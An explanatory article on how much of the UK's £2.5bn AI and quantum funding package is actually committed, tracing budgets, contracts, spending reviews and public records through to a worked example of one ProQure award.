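By early December 2026, the government had named recipients for roughly a tenth of the £2.5bn. About half was in published budgets but had no announced award. The remaining 40%, for buying quantum computers, is a promise that depends on a future Spending Review, the next of which is due in 2027. No single public record covers the money from announcement to payment, so readers have to combine several.

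### The package ranked by firmness

| How firm | What it covers | Amount | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | At least eight investments by the Sovereign AI Fund | Not disclosed; £8m to £80m at the usual sizes | The shares could lose value |
| Recipient named | ProQure firms (£140m), sensing firms (£50m), Quantum Software Lab and National Quantum Computing Centre (£20m), two research hubs (£2.1m) | About £212m, plus Toshiba's contract | Contracts may fall through, or firms may miss milestones |
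| In a budget, no award announced | The rest of the fund and of UKRI's quantum money | About £1.2bn to £1.3bn | Ministers or UKRI could cut it or move it |
| Promised for after March 2030 | Purchase of large quantum computers | Up to £1bn | A later government could decide not to fund it |

A signed contract is the firmest commitment a company can get before it is paid, because the company can sue if it does the work and the government refuses to pay. Press releases rarely make clear whether both sides have signed, so the £212m probably includes awards at different stages. Toshiba Europe had reportedly won a contract by November. The ProQure firms, which account for two-thirds of the £212m, were still waiting for theirs on 5 December.

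An allocation is weaker, though cutting it requires changing a published plan. A promise for the 2030s is weaker still, because a minister can let it lapse without cancelling anything.

### What the next Spending Review has to decide

The 2025 spending review set capital budgets almost five years ahead, to March 2030, so the Treasury can't yet give a department a budget for machines it would buy after that. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* dates the next review to 2027. If that review also sets capital budgets almost five years ahead, they will run to March 2032 and could include the first money for the purchase.

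That would be early enough for an order in 2031, but ministers would have to set aside up to £1bn before independent experts had tested the machines, because ProQure's firms don't have to open their testbeds until mid-2028. Ministers could reasonably allocate a smaller sum in 2027 and leave the rest to the following review. If reviews continue every two years, that would be in 2029, and a general election is due by August that year. A different government might therefore decide how many computers to buy, if any.

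The day after the October 2026 Budget, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, who oversees departmental spending, warned that some departments would face real-terms cuts in the 2027 spending review (Politics Home, *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review*, 2026). A department with a shrinking budget would struggle to add a £1bn purchase without extra money from the Treasury.

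The Treasury could firm up the promise sooner by approving a contract before 2030 and making the payments afterwards, as governments do for warships. The contract could still depend on a machine passing an independent test.

### The escape clauses

Funders have kept the right to change even budgeted amounts. UKRI says its four-year figures should be "treated as a guide" and may not match what it spends.

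Under the UK government's competition notice for ProQure, Innovate UK may revoke its decision to provide funding "without notice" if government commitment to the programme is withdrawn. It can also adjust the funding because of "broader government funding decisions", so it could do so after a general spending cut even if ministers still supported ProQure.

These clauses matter most between the announcement of an award and the signing of the contract. A ProQure winner that hired ten engineers in December 2026 for a January start might still not get the contract. Once both sides have signed, the contract's terms determine what happens if the government wants to stop.

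### The £1.3bn shelved in 2024

Ministers can shelve a technology promise that has no budget. In August 2024, a month after winning the general election, Labour shelved £1.3bn of unfunded computing projects that the Conservatives had announced less than a year before. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, £800m was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would have been 50 times faster than any in the UK. The other £500m was for the AI Research Resource, which now gives start-ups free computing time.

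The science department said the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget. That November, Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, told MPs that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both sides could have been right, because a department can underspend in one year and still have no budget for an £800m machine that takes several years to build.

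The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31m on a building for the computer, treating the announced funding as if it had been allocated. A quantum company that builds a factory because of the £1bn promise would be taking the same risk.

Money that was already in a budget survived. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported that £300m for the AI Research Resource would continue as planned because the funding was in place and the government had distributed it. By this test, UKRI's £1,013m for quantum is much safer than the £1bn purchase. Ministers could not have put the purchase in a budget that ends before the purchase begins, but the lack of a budget is just as much of a risk to the companies.

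Within a year, the government restored most of what it had shelved. In June 2025 it confirmed up to £750m for the Edinburgh supercomputer and an extra £1bn for AI computing, according to the UK Government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. The maximum for Edinburgh was £50m lower than before, but this time the money went into a budget. UKRI's plan allocates £240m to the supercomputer in each of the first two years and £135m in each of the next two.

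Work on the building is now well advanced. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), from the university's supercomputing centre, reports that Narayan signed the beam that completed its frame in September. In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) was still choosing a supplier for the computer and hoped to start the service in the first three months of 2028, more than four years after the Conservatives announced the original project in October 2023. A quantum start-up with a year's cash might not survive a similar delay, even if the government eventually kept its promise.

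### What the October 2026 Budget changed

John Healey's first Budget, on 28 October, increased the Sovereign AI Fund, by £60m according to Koopman. It also made the four-year quantum money less secure by cutting the capital budgets that pay for research. The third main part of the March package, the promise to buy quantum computers, doesn't seem to have changed.

Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, reported that the government decided in June to take 1% from every department's capital budget over four years to help pay for defence. Healey then took another 1% for the three years from 2027-28. Coe estimated that the business department would lose around £1bn of its £62bn capital allocation, the largest share of which goes to UKRI. The department has not yet decided where the cuts will fall, and the details may not come until the 2027 review.

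If UKRI spread the cuts evenly, quantum would lose 1% of its four-year total and another 1% of the £844m planned for the last three years:

1% × £1,013m + 1% × £844m = £18.6m

That small loss would leave £994m, below the "over £1 billion" that ministers announced in March. UKRI may not spread the cuts evenly. It could protect quantum as a government priority, in which case other research would lose more, or it could delay a large project such as ProQure's second phase.

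In the Budget, the government also told UKRI to concentrate £1bn on "big bets" in places with strong industries. This redirects existing money and is separate from the £1bn for quantum computers. Coe expected the money to come from UKRI's budgets for government priorities and for innovative companies, which contain all of the £1,013m for quantum. Quantum companies in Oxford might therefore get more, while a good project outside the chosen places might get less.

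On 5 December, more than five weeks after Healey's speech, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was still citing "a budget of up to £1 billion" for the purchase. The word "budget" overstates how firm the money is, since no department yet has an allocation for it. The statement does show that the new ministers have kept their predecessors' promise, which Labour didn't do for the Conservatives' computing projects in 2024.

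### Where to look for each part of the money

Most public records cover only one stage of public spending: the budget, the award or the payment.

| Part of the package | Where to look | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund: shares | Companies House, the UK company register | The number and price of new shares and, later, who holds them | Most details of deals in companies registered abroad |
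| Sovereign AI Fund: grants | The government's subsidy database | The recipient and value of most awards over £100,000 | How much the recipient has received so far |
| Research hubs and other quantum research | UKRI's database of funded projects | The recipient, dates and value of each award | How much UKRI has paid so far |
| ProQure | The same database, then UKRI's monthly lists of payments over £25,000 | The award and, later, the payments | Whether the computer works |
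| Purchase of quantum computers | The 2027 Spending Review, then Find a Tender | Whether the purchase has a budget and a competition | Anything about payments before a contract exists |

**Supply Estimates** are the yearly spending requests that departments send to Parliament. They show how much a department may spend, but their lines are usually too broad to show ProQure or the Sovereign AI Fund separately. The revised Estimates for 2026-27, due in early 2027, should also show how much of the old science department's budget moved to the business department and how much to the Cabinet Office.

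**Annual accounts** show actual spending, but the first to cover the package will be those for 2026-27, which departments and UKRI will publish in mid-2027 at the earliest. Accounts also record a cost when the work is done, which may be months before the payment. If they show £20m for a programme, companies may not yet have received all of it.

**Find a Tender**, the government's website for public contracts, is a poor guide to ProQure because Innovate UK is using the research exemption in the Procurement Act, so a missing notice doesn't mean there is no contract. It should be a much better guide to the later purchase. A notice inviting bids would be the first solid sign that the purchase had started, and authorities normally have to publish the contract if it is worth more than £5m.

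**Companies House** may reveal what the Sovereign AI Fund doesn't. A UK company has a month to report an issue of new shares, including the number and the price, and its yearly confirmation statement lists its shareholders. Suppose Fractile reported one million new shares at £500 each and later listed British Technology Investments Ltd, which holds the fund's shares, with 20,000 of them:

20,000 × £500 = £10m

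The state would have invested £10m in a £500m round. The method doesn't work if the fund made a loan that later converts into shares, and it needs care if share classes had different prices. British Technology Investments must also file accounts, which should at least give the total value of its investments.

**Parliamentary answers** can fill gaps that no regular publication covers, but only if an MP or peer asks a precise question with one correct answer, such as "How much had Innovate UK paid to ProQure contractors by 30 June 2027?" A minister asked "How much has the government invested in quantum?" could just repeat the £2bn. Members of the public can also ask precise questions in freedom of information requests, which public bodies normally have to answer within 20 working days.

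### Following one award: Infleqtion's £14m

Infleqtion's ProQure award is a good one to follow because the company has disclosed the amount. The early stages are already public:

1. In December 2025 UKRI set aside £1,013m for quantum, including £588m to support companies.
2. On 27 March 2026 Innovate UK opened the ProQure competition, with up to £14m for each winner.
3. On 5 December the business department announced the eleven winners, and Infleqtion gave its award as £14m.

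Each of these sums is part of the one before, so adding them would count the same money up to three times. The link between UKRI's quantum budget and ProQure is likely but unconfirmed.

The next thing to look for is a signed contract. Innovate UK will publish a short description of each winning project, but it may do so before the project starts, so the description isn't proof of a contract. An entry in UKRI's database with a start date and a value would be better evidence, but it would probably show the full £14m from the start, before Infleqtion had been paid anything.

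If the project starts on 1 January 2027 and ends in September 2028, it will last seven quarters. Equal payments would be:

£14m ÷ 7 = £2m a quarter, including VAT

Innovate UK pays in arrears, so the first £2m would be due after the end of March 2027, in the next financial year. It should appear in UKRI's list of payments over £25,000 for the month of payment. The actual payments will probably be uneven because they depend on milestones. A missing payment in spring 2027 could mean a late milestone, a late invoice or a later start, and only Infleqtion or Innovate UK could explain which.

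The delay also affects this year's budget. If all eleven firms had started in October 2026 and spent evenly over two years, they would have done about £35m of work by the end of March. If they start in January and finish on the original date, they would do about £20m by then. UKRI would have to spend the remaining £15m elsewhere this year or get permission to spend it later. An underspend on ProQure in the 2026-27 accounts would therefore reflect the late start, not necessarily a cut.

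### Parliament and the auditors

The House of Commons science committee asked Liz Kendall in December 2025 how her department would measure success in fields such as AI and quantum. In a letter to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, Kendall (2025) pointed to the department's annual report, quarterly updates on the industrial strategy and yearly targets for UKRI. Kendall also wrote that each action in the government's plan for the technology sector had one person accountable for it.

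Most of the measures in the letter concern results, such as patents, jobs and private investment. These measures are useful, but Kendall warned that some benefits could take decades to appear, and MPs could not use any of the measures to check whether a company had been paid. UKRI aims to attract at least £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money, but this is an average across its investments, so quantum could fall well short without UKRI missing its target.

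MPs would now have to ask Reynolds about quantum and Narayan about the Sovereign AI Fund. The most useful request would be for a yearly table of the amounts budgeted, contracted and paid for each part of the package. The National Audit Office, which audits departments' accounts for Parliament, could examine whether the programmes were good value. The best time to examine ProQure would be late 2028, after the testbeds open and before Innovate UK commits up to £75m to each firm in phase 2.
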